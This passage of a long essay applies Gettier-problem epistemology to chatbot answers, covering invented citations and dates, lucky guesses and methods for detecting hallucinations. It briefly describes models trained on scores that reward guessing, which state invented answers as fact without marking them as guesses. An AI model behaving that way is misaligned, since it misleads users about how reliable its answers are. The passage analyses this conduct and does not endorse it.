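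Explanationism also blocks Zagzebski's recipe, which needs a false belief that meets every condition for knowledge except truth, because nobody can believe something because it is true unless it is true. A drawback is that the definition of knowledge then omits justification. Bogardus and Perrin suggest that having good reasons may just be a person's best attempt to find out whether the truth explains the belief. A user with a long record of checked answers has made a good attempt, even though an invented date has misled them.

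Critics have questioned whether the condition is enough for knowledge. In a later paper, Bogardus and Perrin replied to five proposed counterexamples and to Dario Mortini's argument that their view conflicts with a plausible principle about extending knowledge by deduction.

In Pritchard's archer case, one gust blows an arrow off course and another blows it back. A similar case suggests a further problem. Suppose the model correctly recalls that the footbridge opened in 1931. A fault at the company swaps the last two digits, giving 1913, and an unrelated fault in the user's browser swaps them back. Each fault happens only once. The true date still explains the belief, since a different date would have led to a different display. But the user seems as lucky as the archer. Bogardus and Perrin could reply that this is the wrong sort of explanation, but their test for difference-makers doesn't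 show what is wrong with it.

### Whether a number can explain anything

It is unclear how the fact that 16/64 equals 1/4 could start a causal chain that ends with a user's belief, since that fact, unlike the publication of a paper, is not an event with effects. Goldman offered his causal theory only as an account of empirical knowledge, so it does not cover the derivation case.

Bogardus and Perrin think that mathematical truths can explain beliefs. They hold that people grasp a fact as simple as 2 + 2 = 4 directly and would have noticed if it were false. They consider the objection that numbers don't cause anything, so people would have believed the same whatever the truth was, and reply that people can grasp a fact directly even if it has no causal power. Even if this is right, their account doesn't apply to a user who reads "1/4" off a screen without working it out.

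The chain can instead run through other people. Alan Goldman suggested that the truth of Pythagoras's theorem helps explain why mathematicians believe it, and that their belief explains everyone else's. Similarly, people correctly simplified 16/64 and wrote down the result, some of their writing entered the training text, and the model retained the result. How the first people grasped the fact is still a puzzle, but one about all mathematical knowledge rather than about chatbots.

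A model can also calculate an answer that nobody has written down. In another of Alan Goldman's examples, a mouse sits three feet from a four-foot flagpole with an owl on top, and someone uses the Pythagorean theorem to work out that the animals are five feet apart. Goldman says the theorem helps to explain both the belief and the distance. Bogardus and Perrin object that this doesn't show how the distance itself explains the belief. They propose instead that a sound deduction lets a person see the conclusion in the premises, as someone who assembles a jigsaw sees the picture. Davies's *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) disputes their account of deduction and offers two counterexamples in which people know something by deduction although its truth does not explain why they believe it.

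These difficulties matter less for the cancelled sixes, because the answer's truth clearly plays no part in explaining why the model gives it. The model outputs 1/4 because striking out the sixes leaves a 1 and a 4, and the same explanation accounts for its wrong answer to 16/65. An explanationist can therefore say the model was right by accident without first deciding which other fractions count as close, which is an advantage over the safety condition.

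The case is less clear if the model learned to cancel the sixes in 16/64 from pages about that fraction. People write about the trick because it happens to work there, and hardly anyone writes about 16/65, where it fails. The truth of the answer then explains why the pages exist, and so why the model gave it. A user who ignores the working may have learned the answer from a good source, even though the pages present the trick as a joke.

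### The archer's shot

In a 2007 book, Ernest Sosa explains knowledge in terms of ability. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. A skillful shot that hits the target only through luck with the wind is accurate and adroit, but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, which is belief that is true because of a competence the believer used in suitable conditions. An apt belief can't be false, so this definition also blocks Zagzebski's recipe.

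John Greco defends a similar view but understands "because" differently. Greco requires the person's reliable faculties to be the most salient part of the explanation of why they are right, whereas Sosa requires being right to manifest the person's competence. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, illustrates the difference with a glass that breaks when someone throws it on the floor. People would usually explain the breakage by the throw, but the breakage also manifests the glass's fragility.

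One can apply Sosa's terms to a chatbot's answers without deciding whether models have beliefs.

| Answer that the user sees | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's paper, from a retained record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marsh's paper, invented | Yes | No | No |
| "15 June", guessed | Yes | No | No |
| 1/4, reached by cancelling the sixes | Yes | No | No |
| 1/4, remembered, with a bad explanation added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
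| 1931, recalled, after two faults cancel out | Yes | Yes | No |

It takes skill to produce a surname, year and title that look right together, so the invented citation is arguably adroit. But this skill only explains why the citation looks real, not why it is real. Aptness and explanationism seem to give different results for the last row. The opening of the bridge in 1931 explains what appears on the screen, but what appears there is correct because the second fault undid the first, not because of the model's competence.

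These verdicts depend on how one describes the competence. A model that answers most questions about local history correctly might seem to use that general competence even when it invents a date for a footbridge. Pritchard requires that an ability be reliable and fit with a person's other ways of forming beliefs, but the model's ability to answer questions about local history may well be reliable overall. Sosa's mention of suitable conditions is more helpful. Archery requires enough light to see the target, so even a champion who hits it in the dark is lucky. Recalling a date likewise requires a record of it.

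### Asking a stranger for directions

The table assesses the model's competence, but the belief belongs to the user. In *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*, Lackey (2007) argued that a person can gain knowledge without deserving much credit for it. In her example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but mainly because of the passer-by's competence.

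This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that knowledge is success through ability. If a small contribution like Morris's is enough, people in Gettier cases seem to contribute enough too, since many of them reason or observe carefully. If it isn't enough, people get much less knowledge from others than they think.

Greco replied that Morris does have a relevant ability, because he can tell good informants from bad ones. Lackey answered that Morris can avoid toddlers, drunks and tourists with guidebooks, but can't tell a well-informed resident from a plausible liar. Most people are in the same position when a stranger on a plane tells them her name and occupation. Morris's ability explains why he didn't believe something absurd, but not why he is right about the two blocks.

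Greco also argued that people can share credit, as when a footballer scores an easy goal after a brilliant pass. Pritchard thinks this comparison fails because a visitor like Morris forms the belief mostly by trusting a skilled person, rather than just getting help from one. In *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), Wayne Riggs instead distinguished credit as praise from credit as attributability. A success can be attributable to someone who deserves no particular praise for it.

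According to Pritchard, Sosa treats cases like this as knowledge and credits the success to more than one person, here the visitor and the informant. This account fits chatbots well. When a user learns a date that the model has retained, some of the credit belongs to the archivist who recorded it, some to the people who copied it, and some to the model and its developers. The user contributes a little by asking a clear question and being ready to reject an absurd answer.

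The user contributes just as much, including the long history of checked answers, when the model invents the date as when it retains the date from the archivist's record. The user's competence therefore can't be the difference between knowledge and a lucky true belief here. The difference is that the archivist's record and the model's ability to retain it contribute nothing when the date is invented. But much of the appeal of Sosa's and Greco's accounts was that they made knowledge mainly an achievement of the person who has it, and this is lost if the decisive competence belongs to others.

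The developers' contribution is harder to assess. If they trained the model with scores that reward guessing, a correct birthday guess is partly due to their skill, but that skill is in producing a model that scores well. If they had instead penalised errors so heavily that the model answered only when it was at least 90% likely to be right, they would deserve more credit for the truth of its answers, because they would have prevented most of the false ones.

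### A thermometer that is always right

Pritchard added a condition about ability partly because of the example of the broken thermometer and the hidden helper. A man called Temp uses the thermometer to read the temperature of a room. Its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks, the helper, who controls the heating, adjusts the room to match the reading.

Temp's belief is safe, since he is always right when he forms a belief this way. It is also sensitive, because if the temperature had been different, the helper would have changed it to match the reading. Yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. The thermometer's reading should depend on the room's temperature, not determine it. Pritchard says Temp's beliefs have the wrong direction of fit with the facts.

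The Soundslice feature came about in a similar way, since ChatGPT described it before the company built it. Suppose the company went further and secretly added, within minutes, every feature ChatGPT said Soundslice had. Users who believed ChatGPT would nearly always be right, but they would be in Temp's position.

Another of Pritchard's examples suggests that knowing why the claims come true could change this. A man wrongly thinks he is clairvoyant, and his powerful wife fixes horse races so that his predictions come true. Anyone who knows she does this can rely on his tips, even though he cannot foresee the results. Likewise, a user who knew the company's policy could learn from ChatGPT's false description that the feature would soon exist.

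Pritchard calls his combination of safety and ability anti-luck virtue epistemology. On this view, a person knows something if and only if their belief is true, safe and produced by their relevant abilities, so that they deserve significant credit for its being safely true. Their abilities need not be the main explanation of its truth, so the visitor who asks for directions can have knowledge. The safety condition rules out the Gettier cases, and also the driver's belief about the real barn, which Sosa counts as knowledge.

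Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the combination is still too weak, because the ability condition doesn't guarantee the direction of fit that Pritchard introduced it to provide. Like the visitor, Temp uses some ability, since he reads the thermometer correctly and has no sign that it is broken. If the visitor earns significant credit for choosing a sensible-looking passer-by, it is unclear why Temp doesn't. Explanationism handles Temp more simply. He believes that the room is at 20 degrees because the thermometer reads 20 degrees, but the room's temperature doesn't explain that reading.

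The two accounts disagree about an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a brain lesion makes a man believe, without any evidence, that he has a brain lesion. Pritchard thinks the man clearly doesn't know this, because his abilities have nothing to do with his being right. Bogardus and Perrin think he does know it if this is the only belief the lesion produces. They compare the lesion to a very unusual but highly reliable kind of testimony.

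In a similar example, damage to a chatbot's files makes it answer every question with "This model's files are damaged". The damage explains the message, as explanationism requires, but the message doesn't come from any competence of the model or its developers. A user who believed it might seem to learn something, as drivers do from a warning light, although engineers designed the light to come on when something is wrong and the wording of this message is an accident. Bogardus and Perrin would be less willing to call the belief knowledge if the same damage also produced many false statements, because the best explanation of the belief might then be that the model was producing convincing claims whether or not they were true.

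### Inferring a nationality from a surname

Models can also infer answers from patterns in their training text, without having stored the particular fact. Suppose a user asks the nationality of an obscure painter called Virtanen. The model has retained nothing about her, but most people with typically Finnish surnames in its training text are Finnish. It answers "Finnish", which is true.

Such an inference could be right 95% of the time. In a hypothetical catalogue of 1,000 painters about whom the model has retained nothing, 20 are Finnish, and 19 of these have typically Finnish surnames. One of the other 980, a Swede with Finnish grandparents, also has such a surname. If the model answers "Finnish" for every painter with such a surname, it gives this answer 20 times and is right 19 times.

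A second model answers "not Finnish" about every painter. It is right about 980 of the 1,000, or 98%, which is a better record, but its answer doesn't depend on anything about the painter. Similarly, in the lottery case, the ticket holder would believe that any ticket had lost. Bogardus and Perrin quote Alan Goldman, who says that a ticket's losing doesn't make its holder any more likely to believe that it will lose.

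His remark suggests testing whether the fact makes the answer more likely. The second model answers "not Finnish" whether or not the painter is Finnish, so it fails this test. The model that uses surnames answers "Finnish" for 19 of the 20 Finnish painters (95%) and for only one of the other 980 (0.1%), so that answer is far more likely when the painter is Finnish.

This connection also has an explanation, since Virtanen's surname and nationality both came from her Finnish parents. Alan Goldman accepts this kind of connection for knowledge of the future, where present facts explain both a belief and the event that later makes it true. Bogardus and Perrin are stricter about statistical evidence, which they think connects people only with what is probable. On their view, the user might know that Virtanen is *probably* Finnish without knowing that she is. Once the model has the surname, her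 actual nationality makes no further difference to its answer, which would have been the same for the Swede.

On Sosa's account, the answer looks like a good archer's shot. An archer who hits the target 19 times out of 20 is skilled, and each hit can manifest that skill even though another shot may miss. Pritchard warns that the lottery is a problem for this reasoning, because the ticket holder is also good at judging odds, and it's hard to say what else explains why the belief is true. A defender of aptness could answer that the relevant competence is telling Finnish painters from others. The first model is very good at this, while the second can't do it at all despite its better record.

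Competence doesn't rule out luck in a particular case. Suppose the painter grew up in Canada as Anna Brown, took the name Virtanen from a novel, and later became a Finnish citizen for unrelated reasons. The model makes the same reasonable inference as before and is right again. But the inference relies on people getting both their surname and their nationality from their family, and she got neither that way. The model's answer is accurate and adroit but not apt, and a user who believes it is in a Gettier case.

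For a painter whose surname did come from Finnish parents, competence seems a better description than luck. But the model's competence is in estimating what is probable, and its answer was worded as a fact. A user who reads "probably Finnish, judging by the surname" can know that the painter is probably Finnish. A user who reads only "Finnish" is likely to assume that the model has a record of the painter's nationality, and can't tell that one in 20 such answers is wrong.

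## Views on which luck is not what is missing

The accounts so far all accept that a user who believes an invented but true answer has a justified true belief without knowledge, but they disagree about what is missing. Some philosophers reject that starting point. They may deny that the user is justified, or that a Gettier case can involve a chatbot at all, since a chatbot believes nothing. Others say the user does have knowledge, or that it hardly matters whether the user does.

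### When a good record is not a good reason

If users have no good reason to believe chatbots, someone who believes the invented "1931" is in the same position as the card player who picked the jack of hearts. This belief is not knowledge even under the traditional analysis, which therefore needs no extra condition about luck.

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) gives this view its best support by going through five ways people judge claims they find online. Each works badly on the invented citation "Marsh (1998)". One is to ask whether the source is an authority, but Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one because it models how people write, not what they write about. Readers also judge by style, since people who write like experts usually know something about the subject, but a model learns to produce a well-formed citation whether or not the work exists. A reader can also reject a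 claim that is absurd, but Marsh's title is plausible. Comparing several sources helps only if they are different enough, and Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once.

A plausible claim from a person is often worth believing because people tend to mark their guesses as guesses. Chatbots don't do this reliably. Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”* describes Tuyuca, a language spoken in Colombia and Brazil, in which a verb must carry an ending that shows the speaker's evidence. "He played soccer" has five forms, depending on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, found traces such as footprints, was told about it, or is assuming it from the player's habits. In English, a chatbot can output "1931" with no such marking.

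The fifth method, which the footbridge user relied on, is to test a source on questions whose answers one can check and then trust it on others. Magnus calls this calibration and gives an example from 2023 in which it fails. Only a handful of philosophy papers use the label "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", but its topic, the argument from inductive risk, is much discussed. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis straight away, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, the answer could be pretty good, but ChatGPT then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did, whereas the earlier questions to ChatGPT had helped to cause its false answers.

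The footbridge user's record may be misleading for a simpler reason. Perhaps most of the questions the user checked were about the cathedral and the town hall. Many people have written about those buildings, so a model is more likely to have retained their dates than the date of a minor footbridge.

This probably describes many real users, and for them there is no Gettier case to explain. But a user could have a better record of the model's accuracy. Suppose the user draws 200 minor footbridges at random from the archive's list, asks about each in a new conversation with the same version of the model, and finds all 200 dates correct. If the model were wrong about 1.5% of such bridges, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.985^200), so the user has good evidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. The user then draws one more bridge, whose date the model happens not to have retained,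 and the model invents a year that is correct. This user is about as well justified as the reader of a printed guide, but still doesn't seem to know when the bridge opened.

Denying that any chatbot user is justified would also rule out too much, since nobody could then learn a date from a model that had retained it. Magnus doesn't go that far, and advises trusting a chatbot only for a reason that one can explain clearly. The test on 200 footbridges looks like such a reason, but it would stop being one if the company changed the model the next day, which Magnus also warns about.

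### A speaker without beliefs

The traditional analysis is about beliefs, so if models have no beliefs, they can't be in Gettier cases. Šekrst thinks the ordinary notion of belief does not fit language models. For the sake of argument, she treats a model's predictions as "beliefs", and its training data and training process as their justification. A hallucination is then a prediction that the training data does not justify.

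Even on Šekrst's comparison, the model that invents "1931" is not in a Gettier case, because its "belief" is true but unjustified. A better candidate is the version of the Virtanen example in which the model infers the painter's nationality from her surname, but she took the name from a novel. The model's training text supports the inference, but the answer is true by coincidence. Anyone who accepts the comparison could call this a Gettier case for the model as well as for the user.

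Šekrst goes on to ask whether justification logic could help to catch hallucinations. In this logic, the formula t:F means that t is a justification for F. Some versions include an axiom called factivity:

t:F → F

Under the factivity principle, any claim F that has a justification t is true. This makes sense when t is a mathematical proof, and it would block Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases, which has to start from a justified false belief. But Šekrst points out that the principle can't hold for everyday evidence, because a model would then have to treat a claim as true whenever somebody had posted it on social media.

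Whether or not the model has beliefs, the user does, and may be in the same position as the pupils of Lackey's creationist schoolteacher. Suppose she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she has taken from reliable books, and a pupil asks when somebody first found a fossil of that species. The teacher doesn't know and makes up the year 1891, which happens to be right. The pupils believe both statements and have equally good reason to trust her on both, but they seem to know only the first. She believed neither, so her lack of belief can't explain the difference. The pupils know only the first because it came from the books, whereas she made up the second. A date that a model has retained differs in the same way from one that it has invented.

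A defender of the objection could say that the pupils know about evolution only because the people who wrote the books believed it, so knowledge still has to begin with a believer. This reply would allow users to learn dates that an archivist once recorded. But it has trouble explaining how a shopper can learn from a pocket calculator the product of two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

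### Lucky knowledge

The philosopher Stephen Hetherington grants that people in Gettier cases are justified and lucky, but thinks they have knowledge anyway. He and Pritchard argued about this in a four-part exchange in *Contemporary debates in epistemology* (2024), continuing a dispute that goes back to Hetherington's work of 1998 and 2001.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* sets out Hetherington's reasoning. Smith came close to having a false belief, and a false belief is not knowledge, so Smith came close to lacking knowledge. But coming close to lacking something is compatible with having it, just as a passenger who nearly misses a train still catches it. Smith therefore knows, though by luck. On this view, the user who believes the invented "1931" also knows when the bridge opened. According to Hetherington, this sounds odd because nearly all knowledge involves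 much less luck and people aren't used to the exceptions.

He also holds that knowledge can be better or worse. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sees that it is raining knows that it is, and someone who both sees and feels the rain knows it better. This idea can be applied to a partly remembered citation without saying at what point knowledge begins. A user might know the year of Marsh's paper well if the model retained it, less well if the model chose among five plausible years, and very badly if it invented the whole citation.

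In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, Pritchard (2013) replies that people can be lucky to get their evidence and still have knowledge, but not if their belief is true by luck. The bank teller was lucky only to get the evidence, and so is a user who gets a retained date from a chatbot minutes before the service goes offline. But a user's belief in the invented "1931" is true by luck.

Pritchard thinks a belief in a Gettier case has the same fault as a lucky guess, which almost everyone agrees is not knowledge. But Hetherington can say that a guess isn't knowledge because it has no justification, which is a different fault, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

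Pritchard's remark about one example is harder for Hetherington to answer. Someone drinks a glass of pure water, believing it to be pure. A bystander who has just won the lottery would have slipped an undetectable poison into the glass if she had lost. Pritchard thinks that if the drinker found out how lucky she had been, she would not say that she had known. A user who discovered that the model had made up "1931" would probably say something similar, such as "I was right, but I didn't actually know". Hetherington can explain why the user doesn't know *after* the discovery, which removes the justification. But the user is talking about the time before it, when the justification was still in place, and Hetherington would have to say that the user is wrong about this.

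Madison also examines the proposal in detail in *Combating anti anti-luck epistemology* and rejects it, concluding that nobody gains knowledge by reaching the truth accidentally or for the wrong reason.

The two sides may be closer than they appear. The user has the same evidence whether the model retained the date or invented it, so if Hetherington says the user knows the date less well in the second case, something other than evidence must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is how close the user came to being wrong, which Pritchard's safety condition also concerns. If that is the difference, both philosophers find the same fault in the user's belief but disagree about whether a belief with that fault can still be knowledge.

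### True belief without justification

In the early 1990s, Crispin Sartwell defended a still more generous view, that knowledge is simply true belief. Lucky guesses are the obvious counterexample. Sartwell replies that a guess isn't a belief, as *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Beliefs come in systems, so a person can't believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without having other beliefs about numbers.

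This may deal with the card player, who perhaps only guessed. It doesn't help with the footbridge, because there the guess came from the model. The user firmly believes the answer and connects it with other beliefs, for example that the footbridge is older than the 1950s flats beside it. Sartwell therefore has to say that the user knows when the footbridge opened. He has to say the same about the user who had already seen the chatbot invent dates for three other bridges, if that user really believed the fourth date.

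In a weak sense of "know", a person can know something because a language model confabulated it and it happened to be true. Alvin Goldman argued in 1999 that people in many fields outside philosophy can usefully talk of knowledge when they mean only true belief. For example, a council checking how many residents know that the footbridge closes at night will count everyone who gives the right answer, and may not care where they got it.

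For other purposes, this sense is too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal, associated with Edward Craig, that people value knowers as reliable informants. A visitor who wants to find out when the footbridge opened can't pick an informant by checking whose belief is true, because that would require already having the answer. The visitor has to look for something that tends to go with being right, such as having read the plaque. A user with an invented date might seem a good informant, but a visitor who learned where the date came from would ask somebody else.

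Fierro and colleagues also show that "true belief" can be a demanding standard when one applies Sartwell's idea to a model. They count a model as believing a claim only if it is also confident in whatever follows from the claim and believes nothing that contradicts it. When they tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Because these answers contradict each other, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals on this definition. But the researchers concluded that it did know this on the traditional analysis, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. This assumes that a written explanation can serve as the model's justification, which the derivation case gives some reason to doubt.

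### Gettier cases without a narrator

Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, recommends dropping truth, rather than justification, from the definition of knowledge. He starts from the fact that evidence about the world never guarantees what it supports. He imagines reading noon on the clock in a town square and then seeing a second clock that agrees. This is reassuring, but both clocks may take their time from a master clock that someone has set to noon during maintenance. Checking a third clock would still leave room for error. In a Gettier case, a narrator tells the reader that the clock had stopped and that it was noon all the same, but people in real life have no narrator and can only have more or less evidence.

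Norton proposes to call a belief knowledge if experience supports it strongly, whether or not it is true. People who dislike this use of the word can speak of well-supported beliefs instead. Either way, a Gettier case shows only that good evidence can fail, which everybody should have expected. It is also the more fortunate kind of failure, since "no harm was done" when a stopped clock happens to be right, whereas someone may miss an appointment when it shows the wrong time.

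Much of this fits the chatbot user, who has the same evidence whether the model retained "1931", invented it and was right, or invented it and was wrong. But the truth condition probably doesn't cause the trouble Norton sees in it. Any evidence that the footbridge opened in 1931 is equally good evidence that "The footbridge opened in 1931" is true, so someone who accepts fallible evidence can assert both with the same confidence. If the bridge opened in 1954, it is natural to say that the user thought they knew the date but didn't, whereas Norton's definition implies that they did know it opened in 1931.

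Norton also finds plausible Hetherington's suggestion that people who deny knowledge in Gettier cases are demanding infallible evidence without realising it. The pair of retained and invented dates counts against this. A user who gets a retained date from a chatbot also has fallible evidence, yet most people would probably say this user knows the date. They have doubts only about the invented date, so they can't be objecting to fallibility alone.

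People also don't need a narrator to find out that an answer was lucky. They can look for Marsh's paper in the training text, or ask a model that has simplified 16/64 to simplify 16/65. Such evidence is fallible, but Norton thinks fallible evidence is good enough for science. His argument doesn't cover the derivation case, because he limits it to claims that could have been false.

Lucky answers can also do harm. Suppose a model must choose among five equally plausible years for each of 100 papers. It will get about 20 right and 80 wrong. A user who looks up one of the 80 will discover the problem, but a user who looks up one of the 20 is likely to trust the model more, even though its method fails four times out of five.

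### What people count as knowledge

Several of these arguments appeal to what people would say about a case, and researchers have tried to find out. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

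| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that one can't define in other terms | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

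Sartwell's definition was unpopular with the philosophers, but about half of the computer scientists accepted it. The intellectual virtue definition, which is close to Sosa's and Greco's accounts, did best among the philosophers and tied for first among the computer scientists. With only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, a gap of a few percentage points means little. The survey also covered only definitions, not cases. A computer scientist who agrees that knowledge is justified true belief may never have come across a Gettier case, and might give up the definition after reading one.

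In 2024, 54% of the philosophers said that language models did not yet know anything, and 11% said that they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory. These opinions concern much weaker models than today's, and they are about what models know, not what users can learn from them.

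Experiments that present people with actual Gettier cases are more relevant to Hetherington's proposal. Schmidt, Haeffel and colleagues (2024), in *A Response to a Comment on Hall et al. (2024)*, note that experimental philosophers have long debated when lay people attribute knowledge. An influential early study by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2001) seemed to show that not everyone shares philosophers' judgments. Respondents of East Asian or Indian descent were more willing than European Americans to say that the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, and answers also appeared to vary with social class.

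In 2017, Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended not to count some justified true beliefs as knowledge. This makes it harder to dismiss the verdict that such beliefs are not knowledge as a habit of Western philosophers. The wording of the question may still influence the answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers tend to ask whether the belief is *really* knowledge, which invites caution.

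However, John Turri and colleagues found in 2015 that people treat some kinds of luck differently from others. People often attributed knowledge when something threatened to make a belief false but didn't, and were much less willing to when a lucky event changed why the belief was true. The drinker whose water was nearly poisoned seems to be a case of the first kind, so most people may not share Pritchard's verdict that she doesn't know. The invented "1931" is a case of the second kind, because the user expects the date to be right because of some record, but it is right only by coincidence.

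## Which other answers count as close possibilities

A user who suspects that "1931" is an invention can ask the chatbot again. If the next two replies are 1928 and 1935, the first was probably a guess, even if it was right. Researchers have based tests for invented answers on this idea. It also fits the safety condition, under which a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. But asking again reveals only some of the reasons an answer could have been different or false.

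### Three kinds of variation

The first kind of variation occurs because many chatbots pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero the chatbot always picks the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often.

The wording of the question is a second source of variation. "When did the footbridge open?" and "What year did the footbridge open?" mean the same thing, but a model's probabilities depend on the exact text. A third source is a difference in the facts. If the footbridge had opened in 1932, the archive and everything copied from it would have given 1932, and a model trained on that text might have answered differently.

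Resampling tests the first two kinds but can't test the third, because every repetition uses a model trained on text from the same world. Telling the chatbot to suppose that the bridge opened in 1932 doesn't help, since this tests only whether it can follow a supposition.

The table compares four models that all answer "1 January" when a user asks for the birthday of someone born that day.

| Source of the answer | Another sample | Another wording | If the person had a different birthday |
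|---|---|---|---|
| A record that the model recalls reliably | Same answer | Same answer | Answer would change to match |
| A record that the model recalls only sometimes | Often different | Often different | Answer would change to match whenever recall worked |
| A random guess | Nearly always different | Nearly always different | No effect on the answer |
| A default date for everyone without a record | Same answer | Same answer | No effect on the answer |

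Resampling can't distinguish the reliable record from the default date, and it can make the unreliable record look like a guess.

The safety condition covers all three kinds of variation, provided the other possibility is close. The third kind brings back the problem of the builders who nearly finished the footbridge late. The default answer's safety would depend on how easily the person could have been born on another day, unless questions about other people also count as close. The sensitivity condition avoids this problem because it applies however remote the other birthday was, and a belief based on the default date never meets that condition.

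### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the first kind of variation. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in most of their experiments), changing only the random numbers that it uses to pick words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
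3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a number that is zero when every answer is in one group and rises as the answers spread out.

In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that ten replies about the footbridge consist of five for 1931, three for 1928 and two for 1935. The semantic entropy is

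−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

Ten different years would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten replies of 1931 would give zero, even if four read "1931", three "It opened in 1931" and three "The bridge opened in 1931". Grouping replies by meaning matters because counting these wordings as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.09, and the model would look less certain than the one that gave three different years.

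Grouping answers also requires deciding which differences count. In one of their examples, a model gave the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain, even though the answers were the same for a user who wanted only the year.

Farquhar and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one scored as more certain 79% of the time with semantic entropy, and 69% of the time with entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Chance would give 50%.

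"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" defines "confabulations" as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of its examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. If the model is guessing, the right answer is as accidental as the wrong one, but the definition covers only the wrong one.

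The method doesn't make this distinction, because the entropy is a score for the question and is high whichever answer a user sees. A high score can therefore warn a user about a lucky guess. But the evaluation measured how well the score predicted errors, so a high score for a lucky correct answer counted as a false alarm. The 79% may understate how well the method finds guesses.

Semantic entropy can't detect a date that the model gives by default, because ten identical replies have zero entropy. An announcement from the University of Oxford (2024) quotes Farquhar: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method must also miss a consistent answer that is right by luck.

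### Asking who wrote the paper

To check whether a citation is invented, a user can ask about a detail instead of repeating the question. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared this method with asking a model whether a paper exists. They based the method on police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open descriptions. Two witnesses who are making things up can easily both answer "yes", but they are unlikely to invent the same description.

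The researchers first asked six models, including GPT-4, for five references on each of 200 topics in computer science. A search engine found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, and the other models did worse. The researchers then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written each paper, and had the model estimate how much the three answers overlapped. For GPT-4, a real title scored higher than an invented one about 88% of the time. Asking directly whether the paper existed worked about as well for GPT-4, but less well for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods worked best for every model.

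The test is useful in the reference case, where a database search is no help. Suppose a user asks in three new conversations who wrote "Footbridges and Pedestrian Injuries", and the model answers Marsh in the first, Okafor in the second and Lindqvist in the third. A search finds Marsh's paper, but the changing names suggest that the model has no record of it. They don't prove this, because a model may reproduce a real title without having retained its authors, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. In that case only the name "Marsh" would be a guess, and the user's belief that a paper with this title exists would rest on something the model had retained.

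Stable names don't prove that the model has a record either. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was close enough to produce their names. If they had also written a book with the longer title and GPT-4 had no record of it, the citation would have been right by luck and would still have passed the test.

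In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues consider generated titles that exist but are missing from the training text, which is how the reference case arises. They report that these were quite rare. But their search counted every existing title as genuine, so it could not have distinguished titles the model guessed correctly from titles it remembered, and the collections of fake citations have the same limitation.

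### 128 birth dates in 32 wordings

Jacomy and Borra (2024) tested the second kind of variation in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* by asking for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, 32 from each of four lists covering Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia. Half were women, and the lists mixed famous and obscure people. They applied every combination of five small changes to one basic request, such as leaving off the first capital letter or replacing "date" with "day", which gave 2⁵ = 32 wordings. They sent every request to nine model set-ups, 36,864 requests in all, with the temperature at or near zero so that differences would come from the wording and not from chance.

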